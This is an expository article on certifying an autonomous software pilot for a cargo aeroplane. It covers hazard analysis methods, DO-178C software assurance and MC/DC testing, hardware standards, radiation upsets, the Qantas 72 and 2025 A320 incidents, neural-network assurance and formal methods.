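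The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including the information each controller gets back. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether danger could result if the controller failed to give it, gave it in the wrong circumstances, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about, whether or not anything had broken.

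One command on the cargo aeroplane is "turn towards the chosen site". If the software pilot gives it too late, the site could be out of reach. The analyst asks what might cause the delay, and one possibility is that the software pilot was waiting for a picture from the terrain camera. The diagram shows that the electrical system controls the camera's power, so the analyst asks when that system switches the camera off. This would lead to a new requirement to keep the camera powered until the aeroplane has landed.

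A generator FMEA could lead to the same discovery if the engineer followed the effects far enough. STPA makes the discovery more likely because the analyst has to look at the connections between systems, but someone still has to draw the diagram correctly and think of the scenario.

### Which method finds more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees in an experiment with 21 students, who wrote software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used a different method for each system.

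| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness and time were statistically significant. But the students had little experience of safety analysis, and only one group tried each method on each system. The researchers also had no independent list of correct answers. They divided each method's count by the total from all three, so the shares in the first column add up to exactly 1. STPA therefore contributed the most requirements to that total, which is weaker evidence of effectiveness than finding the most requirements on an independent list.

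The results were closer in the car study by Sulaman and colleagues, where FMEA found 21 hazards in the collision-avoidance system and STPA found 22. Many hazards appeared in both analyses, but 11 of the STPA hazards had no match in the FMEA, and eight of the FMEA hazards, including an attacker posing as a measuring device, had no match in the STPA. The two methods found similar proportions of software hazards, though STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for communication errors.

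In *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026) used STPA, a functional hazard assessment and fault trees, but not FMEA, to analyse a stall warning system. They identified eight failure conditions, 12 minimal cut sets and 31 unsafe control actions. They say that nine of the unsafe control actions were found by STPA but missed by the other methods. One was a delay in pushing the nose down when a sensor's signal kept dropping out, a timing problem that a fault tree can easily miss. Another, an angle-of-attack error with no warning during extreme manoeuvres, seems less new because their hazard assessment had already listed an angle-of-attack error with no warning and graded it catastrophic.

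In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Leveson and colleagues, who developed STPA, applied it to the wheel-brake example from the original ARP4761. They concluded that aviation needs a better process for complex, software-intensive systems. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations.

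The evidence supports using STPA as well as FMEA, but not instead of it. STPA has no step for calculating a probability, so it can't show that a random failure is rare enough. SAE International has taken a similar position. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) describes SAE's AIR6913 as guidance for companies that already use ARP4761 or ARP4754 on adding STPA as a supplement.

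### What carries over to a software pilot

FMEA and fault trees apply directly to the equipment a software pilot runs on. The processors, sensors and power supplies fail in the same ways as those on any other aircraft, so engineers can estimate how often each part fails and calculate the probability of combined failures, though there is more to analyze without a crew.

Failure modes and effects analysis applies to a software pilot's judgement only by analogy. Engineers can list the kinds of bad decision it could make and trace each one's effect on the aeroplane, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) should help them find more. But they can't assign a credible rate to choosing the wrong field, so a fault tree that includes this event can't give a credible overall rate.

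A second copy of the software pilot would not help, because given the same information it would choose the same bad field. In the earlier calculation, the shared proportion would be 100% instead of 1%. If one copy would choose badly with probability p, both would do so with probability p, not p².

Using two different programs protects only against errors they do not share. The Certification Management Team notes that using different compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, may protect against a compiler error but not against a mistake in the source code or the requirements. Rewriting the same requirement in another form does not make it independent either. The authorities prefer a backup that does something different and simpler, ideally with fewer sensors. The stored-list backup described earlier would therefore be a better candidate than a second program that also compares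 fields by camera.

A software pilot would probably still have some exposure to a shared error, which its developer would find unusually hard to justify. The authorities will consider service history, simplicity, extra testing and, in very few cases, action by the crew as justification. A new software pilot has no service history, is not simple and has no crew to correct it. Only extra testing remains, and the authorities do not accept it as a substitute for error tolerance.

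## What does software certification establish?

For software, development assurance means evidence that the developers wrote down what the program must do, built it to match, and looked hard for mistakes. The usual standard is DO-178C, which RTCA issued in December 2011 to replace editions from 1982, 1985 and 1992. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable method, and a developer who chooses it must meet every objective for the software's level.

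An objective is a result to achieve, such as source code that complies with its requirements. The standard mostly lets developers decide how to achieve it.

### From requirement to code and back

The developer first writes five plans. In one, it explains to the authority how the project will meet the standard. The others cover development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management (control of versions).

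Requirements come next, at two levels of detail. High-level requirements state what the software as a whole must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes low-level requirements as contracts on the individual modules.

Suppose a high-level requirement is that the cargo aeroplane's software pilot must start a forced landing when the engine has stopped and either a runway or a surveyed field is within gliding range. The low-level requirement specifies the three input signals and how to combine them, and the code may be a single line. Testers write tests from the requirement and set the expected answers in advance. Tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer had written, including the mistakes.

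Developers also record which requirement each piece of code and each test belongs to. They follow these links in both directions to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. Sometimes a designer has a good reason to add a requirement that doesn't follow from a higher-level one, such as ignoring the range signals for half a second after start-up. The designer has to report this "derived requirement" to the safety engineers, who graded the hazards without knowing about it.

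Configuration management lets the developer rebuild exactly the program it tested. Every requirement, source file, test and tool has an identity and a version. For some objectives, the standard also requires independence, which means someone other than the author must do the checking. A programmer who has misread a requirement would probably misread it again when writing the test.

### What changes with the level

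| Level | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | Plans, high-level requirements and tests against them, version control, quality assurance |
| C | 62 | Checks of the low-level requirements, design and source code; tests of the low-level requirements; statement coverage |
| B | 69 | Decision coverage; checks that the requirements and design suit the computer they will run on, and that the design and code are verifiable |
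| A | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage; checks on machine code that has no counterpart in the source code |

The biggest step is from level D to level C, where the authority starts to consider how the program works internally. At level D, the FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design.

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, although its tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower. Level A also requires independent checks on more of the work. But nobody derived the two extra objectives from the hundredfold difference, and it would be hard to show that meeting them makes software fail a hundred times less often.

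### Four tests out of eight

The types of coverage in the table are all structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement. Decision coverage also requires them to make every decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) further requires, for each condition within a decision, a pair of tests showing that the condition can change the outcome by itself.

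The forced-landing rule has the form "A and (B or C)". Three true-or-false conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: engine stopped | B: runway in range | C: field in range | Start forced landing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

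Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, the engine condition, and have different outcomes, so this pair shows that A can change the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. MC/DC avoids far more tests as the number of conditions grows. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve decision coverage. But if the programmer had forgotten about fields and written "A and B", those two tests would still pass, and test 4 would fail.

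MC/DC can miss mistakes too. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the expected answers, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. In service, the aeroplane would start a forced landing with a working engine whenever it passed a surveyed field. Changing test 2 to have the engine running, no runway in range and a field in range would catch the mistake. The test would still isolate A when paired with test 4, but the faulty code would give the wrong answer.

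No set of tests would show what the requirement leaves out. If the engine stops with nothing in range, the rule gives no instruction, and test 3 counts that as correct. Unless another requirement covers this case, there is no procedure for the aeroplane to follow.

Rushby identifies three purposes for coverage. It makes testing of the code more thorough. It also forces developers to write detailed requirements, because tests derived from vague ones would not reach every branch. And it reveals code that no test can reach, which might still run in circumstances nobody expected. When coverage falls short, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. Full coverage means that this search has ended, but it does not measure reliability, and an engineer cannot convert it into failures per hour.

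### Reviews and tools

The authority's reviewers read only a sample of the material, for instance by following one requirement through the design and code to the test results. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) describes four such reviews, known as stages of involvement.

The planning review takes place when most of the plans are complete, and reviewers ask whether following them would satisfy the standard. The development review typically takes place once at least half of the requirements, design and code are ready, and reviewers check that the developers are following the plans. At the verification review, held about halfway through testing, reviewers make the same check on the tests and coverage. At the final review, they examine the finished version and any problems still open.

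If a developer has misunderstood an objective, a review halfway through leaves less work to redo than a review at the end. But the four reviews are no longer a fixed scheme in the United States. The current edition of the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) bases the scope and number of reviews, "if any", on factors such as the software's level, its novelty and the developer's experience. A first software pilot at level A would presumably get close attention on all these grounds.

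Developers use other programs to write and check the software, and these can also contain errors. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification, meaning its own evidence of fitness, if developers use it to replace or reduce work without checking its output. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to tools that could insert an error into level A software, such as a program that generates code from a model. A tool that could only miss an error usually falls under the least strict level, but its developer must do more if the project uses the results to skip other checks on level A or B software.

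Compilers can introduce errors, but Rushby notes that developers usually don't qualify them because the work would be so onerous. This is one reason developers test the executable code so extensively.

### Why it seems to work

Rushby connects evidence of correctness to failure rates using the probability that a program is "perfect", an idea other researchers had proposed. A perfect program never causes a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is stronger than correctness, because a correct program only has to meet its written requirements, which may be wrong.

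A perfect program cannot fail, so all the risk comes from imperfect ones:

P(software fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and typically ask for enough random testing to show that the second is below 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, so they set the second factor to 1 and rely on the development process to make the first small. If level A software really does fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, then development under the 1992 edition, DO-178B, must have left only about a one-in-a-billion chance that the program was imperfect.

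Rushby doubts this. By 2011 there had been an accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents involving software, on systems with far fewer than 10⁹ hours of operation. The true failure rate may therefore be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete systems and aircraft on a huge scale without claiming credit for it under DO-178B, and Rushby thinks this could plausibly bring the second factor below 10⁻³. The standard would then have to supply only the rest:

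10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

On these figures, about one level A program in 10,000 would contain a dangerous flaw. The estimate is rough, and Rushby admits he took shortcuts, partly because the formula uses failures per use and the targets use failures per hour. But it plausibly explains how a careful process and extensive testing could together produce very reliable software, even though neither alone could justify 10⁻⁹.

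Some of the credit may belong to the industry rather than to the standard. Airliners resemble one another, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart. The few companies that build their systems mostly have long experience and a strong safety culture, and aircraft manufacturers have traditionally supervised them closely. Rushby was already worried in 2011 that outsourcing was weakening these habits. A start-up writing the first software pilot could comply fully with DO-178C without that experience, culture or supervision.

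### The safety record

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) make the narrower claim that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178.

This is an impressive record, given how much software airliners carry. Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby credits ground-proximity warning systems, which depend on software, with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had caused half of all aviation deaths.

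But the claim depends heavily on what "failure" means. If software fails only when it departs from its requirements, then the two 737 MAX crashes do not count as software failures, because MCAS moved the stabiliser as Boeing had specified. The claim is true in that sense, but it does not show that software meeting its requirements is safe.

The safety record also comes from software that flew with human pilots. When a program misbehaved, a crew was usually there to disconnect it or work around the problem, and the faults they contained do not appear in crash counts. A software pilot would need its own record from flights without that help.

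The record also does not show how much DO-178C itself contributes, because companies do not publish their internal data and no comparable fleet flies with software developed another way. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) quotes an expert who called belief in the effectiveness of such standards "superstition, not science or engineering". That seems too harsh, since a method that had no effect would be unlikely to accompany so few coding errors in accident reports. Rushby found no coding errors behind the known failures of flight software, which is roughly what one would expect if the standard is good at making code match its requirements and weaker at making the requirements right.

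### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. One of its three air data units began sending false spikes among its normal readings, including impossible values for the angle of attack.

Engineers had designed the flight control computers to handle bad readings. If one angle-of-attack value differed too much from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds before returning to live data. This method handled single spikes and most patterns of multiple spikes. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as genuine.

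That happened, and the computers pushed the nose down to correct a dangerous angle that did not exist. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the aeroplane pitched down again, more gently. The crew recovered both times and diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

Australian investigators traced the pitch-downs to the algorithm. The software had run as designed, but the designers had not foreseen that one unit could produce spikes at that spacing. Testers working from the specification would have had no reason to include such a pattern, and a coverage tool would not have flagged the omission, since other tests could have run the same lines of code.

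The investigators knew of no other event caused by this flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. That is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, although a single event is weak evidence for a rate. It does show how long a mistaken requirement can stay hidden in heavily used software. Airbus redesigned the algorithm afterwards.

### Code and learned weights

Much of a software pilot would be ordinary code. It would calculate gliding range, look up runways, decide when to start a forced landing and send commands to the autopilot. Engineers can write requirements for all of this, trace them to the code and test it. DO-178C fits this part as well as it fits any flight computer, and is just as weak when the requirements are wrong.

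Code that somebody else wrote poses a practical difficulty, because a software pilot might well use a commercial operating system or open-source libraries whose developers never kept the records that DO-178C calls for. An RTCA committee is drafting a supplement on this. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that a member asked in December whether off-the-shelf software could reach a high level of criticality, and that the FAA and EASA representatives each replied that they needed more information. In June 2026, the FAA (2026) still listed the supplement as work in progress, with a new edition of its software circular to follow.

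Learned components are a deeper problem. A software pilot might use a neural network to judge from camera pictures whether a field is clear. The network computes its answer from the picture through a long series of multiplications and additions, using millions of numbers called weights. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives mostly correct answers on example pictures.

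The network might be required to reject a field with a fence across it. No particular weight implements that requirement, and many weights that help the network recognize fences also help it recognize ditches and trees. A reviewer also can't trace a weight back to a requirement, because the only explanation for a weight of 0.31 is that training produced that value. The network has high-level requirements and weights, but nothing in between that a programmer could implement or a reviewer could check.

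Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because the code that runs the network is short and repetitive, and processing a single image may run nearly all of it. If the developer replaced the trained weights with random ones, the network would be useless, but the same tests could report much the same coverage.

Levy and Perl contrast neural networks with deterministic code, which developers can check systematically against defined requirements. The main difference is probably that a network has no detailed statement of what each part should do. Determinism matters less, because a network with fixed weights can be just as repeatable as any other program.

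DO-178C has a category, parameter data items, for data that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. A table of the aeroplane's gliding performance at different weights and speeds might be one, and an engineer can compare its entries with flight-test results. A developer could also put a neural network's weights in this category, but that would not help much, because nobody has a correct value to compare each one with.

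Qualifying the training program as a tool could show that the program carried out the training procedure correctly, but not that the example pictures included enough fences. The proposed alternative, learning assurance, therefore relies on evidence from the data and the network's performance.

### When the software changes

Before modifying approved software, the developer has to carry out a change impact analysis. The FAA expects this analysis to establish how far the change extends, what it affects and how much verification the developer must repeat. The developer then does that verification and summarises the analysis for the authority.

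To fix the misplaced brackets in the forced-landing rule, the developer would correct one line, add the test that should have caught the error, rerun the module's tests and measure coverage again. The links between requirements and code would show what other code uses the result, such as the function that steers towards the field, and the tests for that code would need repeating too. Safety engineers would also have to consider the effect on the aeroplane, because even a small edit can greatly affect how it flies.

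Reusing old software can require work even without changing it. The developer has to check its service history and open problem reports, and whether its level is high enough for the new aircraft. The cargo aeroplane's autopilot goes from level D to level A once the pilot is gone, so the developer would have to extend the evidence to cover 71 objectives instead of 26.

The effects of retraining a neural network are much harder to contain. If a developer adds pictures of fences and retrains the network, every weight may change, and the network could get better at recognising fences but worse at recognising ditches. Because no links connect the requirements to the weights, the analysis cannot show that any behaviour is unaffected. The safe assumption is that the developer must repeat all the tests of the network's behaviour.

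The FAA also expects protection against corrupted or incomplete loading, a way to verify the installed software's part number, and safeguards against accidentally starting a load in flight. A software pilot that kept learning in flight would defeat the purpose of these controls, because after the first adjustment the aeroplane would be flying with a version that nobody had tested.

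## What does hardware certification add?

Software tests show how a program behaves on a working computer. Engineers need other evidence that the computer will keep working in flight and that its makers have checked its chips for design errors. Two standards cover most of this, DO-254 for the design of electronics and DO-160 for testing whether finished equipment can withstand conditions on an aircraft.

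### Logic built into a chip

RTCA issued DO-254 in 2000. By then companies were using chips to perform logic that they might once have written as software, and DO-178 did not cover logic built into chips. One common type, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), is a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The designer describes the circuit in a language that looks much like program code, and a tool converts the description into connections. The description could easily contain misplaced brackets like those in the forced-landing rule.

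DO-254 treats a device as simple only if tests and analysis can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions. A chip's 64 on-off inputs can be combined in about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ways, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years, even if the chip's output depended only on its current inputs. Developers of complex devices therefore need a planned process, much as software developers do.

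Engineers write the requirements, choose an overall design, work out the details, build the device and prepare it for production, checking each stage against the one before. Verification starts in simulation, where they can watch any signal inside the circuit. They then test the physical chip, because real signals may arrive later than in simulation.

At levels A and B, developers must also carry out functional failure path analysis, which finds the parts of the circuit that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. Suppose one chip on the cargo aeroplane contains the timer that hands over to the backup when the software pilot has chosen no landing site, and a counter that logs flight hours for mechanics. The engineer starts from the failure "no handover" and works back through the timer to its clock and reset signal. The hours counter is not on this path unless a fault in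 it could reset the timer.

The developer then needs stronger evidence for everything on the path. One option is elemental analysis, which measures whether the tests have exercised each element of the circuit, much as structural coverage does for code. Other options include formal methods and a design that tolerates the fault. As with software, all of this mostly checks the chip against its requirements, which may be wrong.

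### Heat, lightning and radio

DO-160, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-14, sets laboratory tests for finished equipment. According to EUROCAE's *ED-14G* (2011), the test conditions represent those the equipment may meet in flight. The standard groups these conditions into categories because a sensor on an engine is exposed to harsher conditions than a computer in a cooled bay.

For one category of equipment in a temperature-controlled bay, the operating range is −15 °C to 55 °C. At the upper limit, testers let the equipment reach a steady temperature and then run it for at least two hours. This test could be difficult for a software pilot's hardware, because fast processors produce a lot of heat and many commercial ones slow down to avoid overheating. If a processor passed only by running at half speed, the software pilot might no longer choose a landing site in time.

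In one lightning test, engineers inject electrical pulses into the connector pins to check whether the circuits survive. In another, they send pulses through the cables while the equipment is running and watch for malfunctions. They also expose the equipment to strong radio signals and measure its own emissions, which could interfere with the aeroplane's radios.

The current edition of DO-160, G, dates from December 2010. The FAA accepts it and three earlier editions in *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E, F, and G* (2011). EUROCAE invited comments on a draft replacement that updates every section in *Open Consultation for ED-14H* (2025). RTCA planned to publish its version, DO-160H, in March 2026, but was still offering edition G in June.

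Edition G has no test for cosmic radiation. High-energy particles from space produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and a single neutron can change a 0 stored in a chip to a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset. The chip is undamaged and works normally afterwards, but the program may be using a wrong number.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual protections. Airliners typically have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits used to detect and correct a flipped bit, but this does not protect numbers inside the processor. The main defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and compare the results. Daniels and his colleagues also built a software defence into the Airbus A380's landing gear system by keeping three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could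 detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when the nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people aboard, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

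The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, wrote in its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the event "likely" happened during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers move the elevators, which pitch the aeroplane, and the ailerons, which roll it. The second ELAC was faulty, according to a service report seen by the news site AirlineGeeks and described in *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*.

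Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that strong radiation from the Sun could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The concern was a recent ELAC standard called L104. EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. EASA's order required airlines to replace or modify affected computers before the next flight, to return them to the earlier standard, L103+. Airlines could fly an aeroplane up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

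The problem was urgent because a recurrence could endanger the aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, describes the worst case as an elevator movement that overloads the aircraft's structure.

Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, about half the A320 family in service. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the order covered 2,007 US aircraft, about 550 of which might need the change, at three hours' labour each. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected jets only needed to return to earlier software.

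Airlines fixed the problem quickly, but the cause is less certain. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a particle strike. This is reasonable evidence, but it relies on elimination. A flipped bit leaves no damage to find, and the tests could not rule out causes that Airbus hadn't considered.

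The Sun probably did not cause the incident. SIDC found that no solar proton event was in progress and considers a cosmic ray from elsewhere more likely. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, states that solar radiation was elevated during the incident but gives no measurements. SIDC's account is more convincing because it compares the date with the space-weather record. The cause matters because ICAO's regional office recommended using space-weather advisories in operational decisions, and these would not warn of a cosmic ray that arrives when the Sun is quiet.

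The NTSB's preliminary account refers to a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor and doesn't mention radiation. In August 2026, NTSB Reports still carried that text and the investigation was still open. The two explanations are compatible, since a particle could have flipped a bit and caused an error that the software should have handled. In July, EASA was still calling the ELAC malfunction a "possible" factor.

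Nobody has published the flaw in L104. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the update as designed to protect against loss of control in flight. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that the update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection of its own, but he says this is a guess. If he is right, hardware testing alone would not have found the problem, because the same physical upset could be harmless under one software version and dangerous under the next.

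### When programs share a processor

Most new processors have several cores that can run different programs at the same time. The cores usually share memory and the connections to it, so one program can slow another even when neither has a fault.

Suppose the cargo aeroplane calculates its gliding range on one core in 20 milliseconds. The core spends 8 of these on arithmetic and 12 waiting for data from memory. When the engine stops, a second core starts processing pictures of possible fields, and the heavy memory traffic makes each wait four times longer. The calculation now takes:

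8 + (4 × 12) = 56 milliseconds

If the deadline is 50, the software pilot misses it only during an emergency. Tests of the range program on its own would not have shown this.

EASA published guidance on the problem, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. Developers must identify interference channels, the routes by which programs can interfere with one another, and show that they have prevented or limited the effects. They must also show that the programs will finish on time on the final processor. If the system isolates the programs well enough, developers can test each program's timing separately. Otherwise, they must test with all the programs running together and justify their claim that the tests included the worst case.

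That claim is hard to support if the chip's maker has not explained how the cores take turns. Turning off all but one core removes the problem, but it also removes most of the computing power.

### Chips without design records

A company can keep the records that DO-254 calls for when it designs its own chip for an aircraft, but not when it buys a processor. Commercial chip makers design for much larger markets, treat many details as trade secrets and may change a product without much notice.

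EASA's AMC 20-152A therefore calls for different evidence about complex commercial devices. The developer reviews the maker's published list of known defects, defines which functions of the chip it will use, and verifies that the chip works in that configuration. It must also prevent unused functions from interfering and track changes to the part. Running the flight software on the real chip adds some assurance, because a design error in a commonly used instruction would probably show up. This is a sensible compromise for a processor that millions of customers have used, although few of them will have used it in the same way.

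The compromise is even harder to justify for graphics processors. They suit neural networks because they perform thousands of multiplications at once, but these operations compete for memory inside one chip. Manufacturers disclose little about how the chip schedules them. The driver and mathematical libraries that control the chip are also large programs that need evidence under DO-178C.

Suppliers have found ways around some of this for cockpit displays. CoreAVI, for example, has sold drivers for AMD graphics chips with certification records. Vendors call such products "certifiable", meaning they come with documents an aircraft developer can use, not that an authority has approved the chip for running a neural network. There seems to be no public record of an approval for a neural network doing level A work on a graphics processor or a specialised accelerator. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*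 described ED-324, an industry standard for products containing AI, as still under development.

### Which networks could fly?

A developer could avoid the problem of missing records by building its own neural-network processor in an FPGA. DO-254 suits this kind of circuit well because it mostly repeats a few simple operations and its timing can be very regular. However, the processor would be slower.

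Suppose a network needs 10 billion operations to evaluate one picture of a field, and the FPGA performs 20 billion per second. Evaluating three pictures of each of ten fields takes 15 seconds. The cargo aeroplane, gliding at 40 metres per second, covers 600 metres in that time and loses 60 metres of height. A graphics processor 100 times faster would finish in 0.15 seconds, but the developer would have much weaker evidence about how the processor works. The developer can accept the delay, shrink the network or try to persuade the authority to accept the faster chip.

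Developers often shrink a network by storing each weight in one byte instead of four, which might turn a weight of 0.31 into 0.307. Each change is tiny, but millions of them can alter some of the network's answers. A different chip can also alter them if it rounds differently or adds numbers in a different order. Results from the training computers therefore don't count for the aeroplane, and the developer has to repeat the tests with the final weights on the final hardware.

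Larger networks also use more memory, so radiation is more likely to flip some of their bits. SIDC reports that bit flips in aircraft memory could have reached around 60 per hour per gigabyte during a solar storm in November 2025. A network with 100 million one-byte weights takes up a tenth of a gigabyte, so without protection it would have about six flips an hour, or one flip for every two five-minute glides. Radiation at cruising altitude reached nearly ten times its normal level in that storm, so the rate on an ordinary day would be much lower.

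Many bit flips would do no harm. In the common four-byte format, flipping the least significant bit of 0.31 changes it by about 0.00000003. Flipping the top bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, turns 0.31 into roughly 10³⁸, which could overwhelm everything else in the calculation.

Weights are fairly easy to protect because they should never change in flight. The computer can use error-correcting memory, check the weights regularly against a stored checksum, and reload them if they differ. The intermediate results inside the processor are harder to protect, because they differ for every picture and have no stored copy. One solution is to run the network twice and compare the answers, which would double the 15 seconds to 30. A second processor could do the repeat run at the same time, but it would add weight and heat, and the failure analysis would have to cover it.

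## What can formal methods prove about a software pilot?

Formal methods use mathematics to check a program, or a model of it, for every input or sequence of events that the model allows, whereas a test checks only one set of inputs. The four tests of the forced-landing rule achieved full coverage but still missed the misplaced brackets. A proof has to hold for all eight combinations of the three conditions, so an attempt to prove the faulty code correct would have failed.

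A proof is only useful if the tool is sound, meaning that the program has every property the tool reports as proved. Urban and Miné (2021) point out in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that no tool can automatically decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Sound tools therefore need human help, accept only certain programs, or reject some correct programs.

### Three families of methods

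| Family | What the engineer supplies | What a successful result guarantees | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | The program and a logical statement of what each part must do | Each part does what its statement requires for all permitted inputs | Engineers must write extra statements and help with the harder proofs |
| Model checking | A model with a finite number of states, or sometimes the program itself, and a property | No sequence of events in the model violates the property | The number of states grows very quickly |
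| Abstract interpretation | The program and the ranges of its inputs | Certain errors, such as division by zero, cannot happen | False alarms |

In theorem proving, the engineer typically writes a contract for each function. For the cargo aeroplane's gliding-range function, the contract might state that if the input height is zero or more, the range returned is at most ten times that height. The tool works backwards through the code to find what must be true at the start for the range to be within that limit, and a solver tries to prove that this follows from the condition on the input height. For a loop, the engineer usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats.

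A model checker starts from the initial state and follows every branch, testing a property in each state it reaches. If the property fails, the tool prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into about a million states, and thirty into about a billion, so engineers have to leave most of the world out of the model.

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with a simpler description, such as a range. If a program divides by airspeed, and the airspeed is always between 30 and 60 metres per second, a tool using this method can rule out division by zero without trying any particular speed. The simplification can also cause false alarms. Suppose a program stores a height h between 0 and 1,200 metres, calculates h + 50, and later divides by the difference between the two, which is always 50. A tool that tracks only the two ranges,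 0 to 1,200 and 50 to 1,250, would calculate a difference between −1,150 and 1,250. Because that range includes zero, the tool would warn of a possible division by zero.

### What a proof can replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs in place of some tests of code against its requirements. Structural coverage does not apply to a proof. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe four activities that take its place:

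- Developers show that they have fully verified each requirement, and they justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- They show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- They show that the code contains no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs.
- They look for code that matches no requirement. This has to be done by review or another non-formal analysis, because a practical formal tool would miss some of it.

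The check for complete requirements can pass a rule that sometimes gives a useless answer. The forced-landing rule would pass because it gives an answer in all eight cases, even though its answer is "no" when the engine has stopped and nothing is in range. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement.

Most proofs are about source code, but the aeroplane runs machine code, so developers must also show that the compiler preserved the properties they proved. They still test the software on its hardware. Airbus also continued to test the high-level requirements, because its engineers wrote those in ordinary language.

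### Proof in the aircraft industry

Airbus has used proof in place of some unit tests since 2002, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. An engineer writes the low-level requirements in logic, a programmer writes each function in C, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the function meets its requirements. Airbus has applied this "unit proof" to parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Airbus started before DO-333 existed, so it had to get the authorities to accept the method as an alternative to the standard one.

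Unit proof verifies each function separately, so it can miss errors that arise when a programmer writes one function to call another but misunderstands what the other does. Souyris and colleagues were working on proofs of whole groups of functions to catch these errors.

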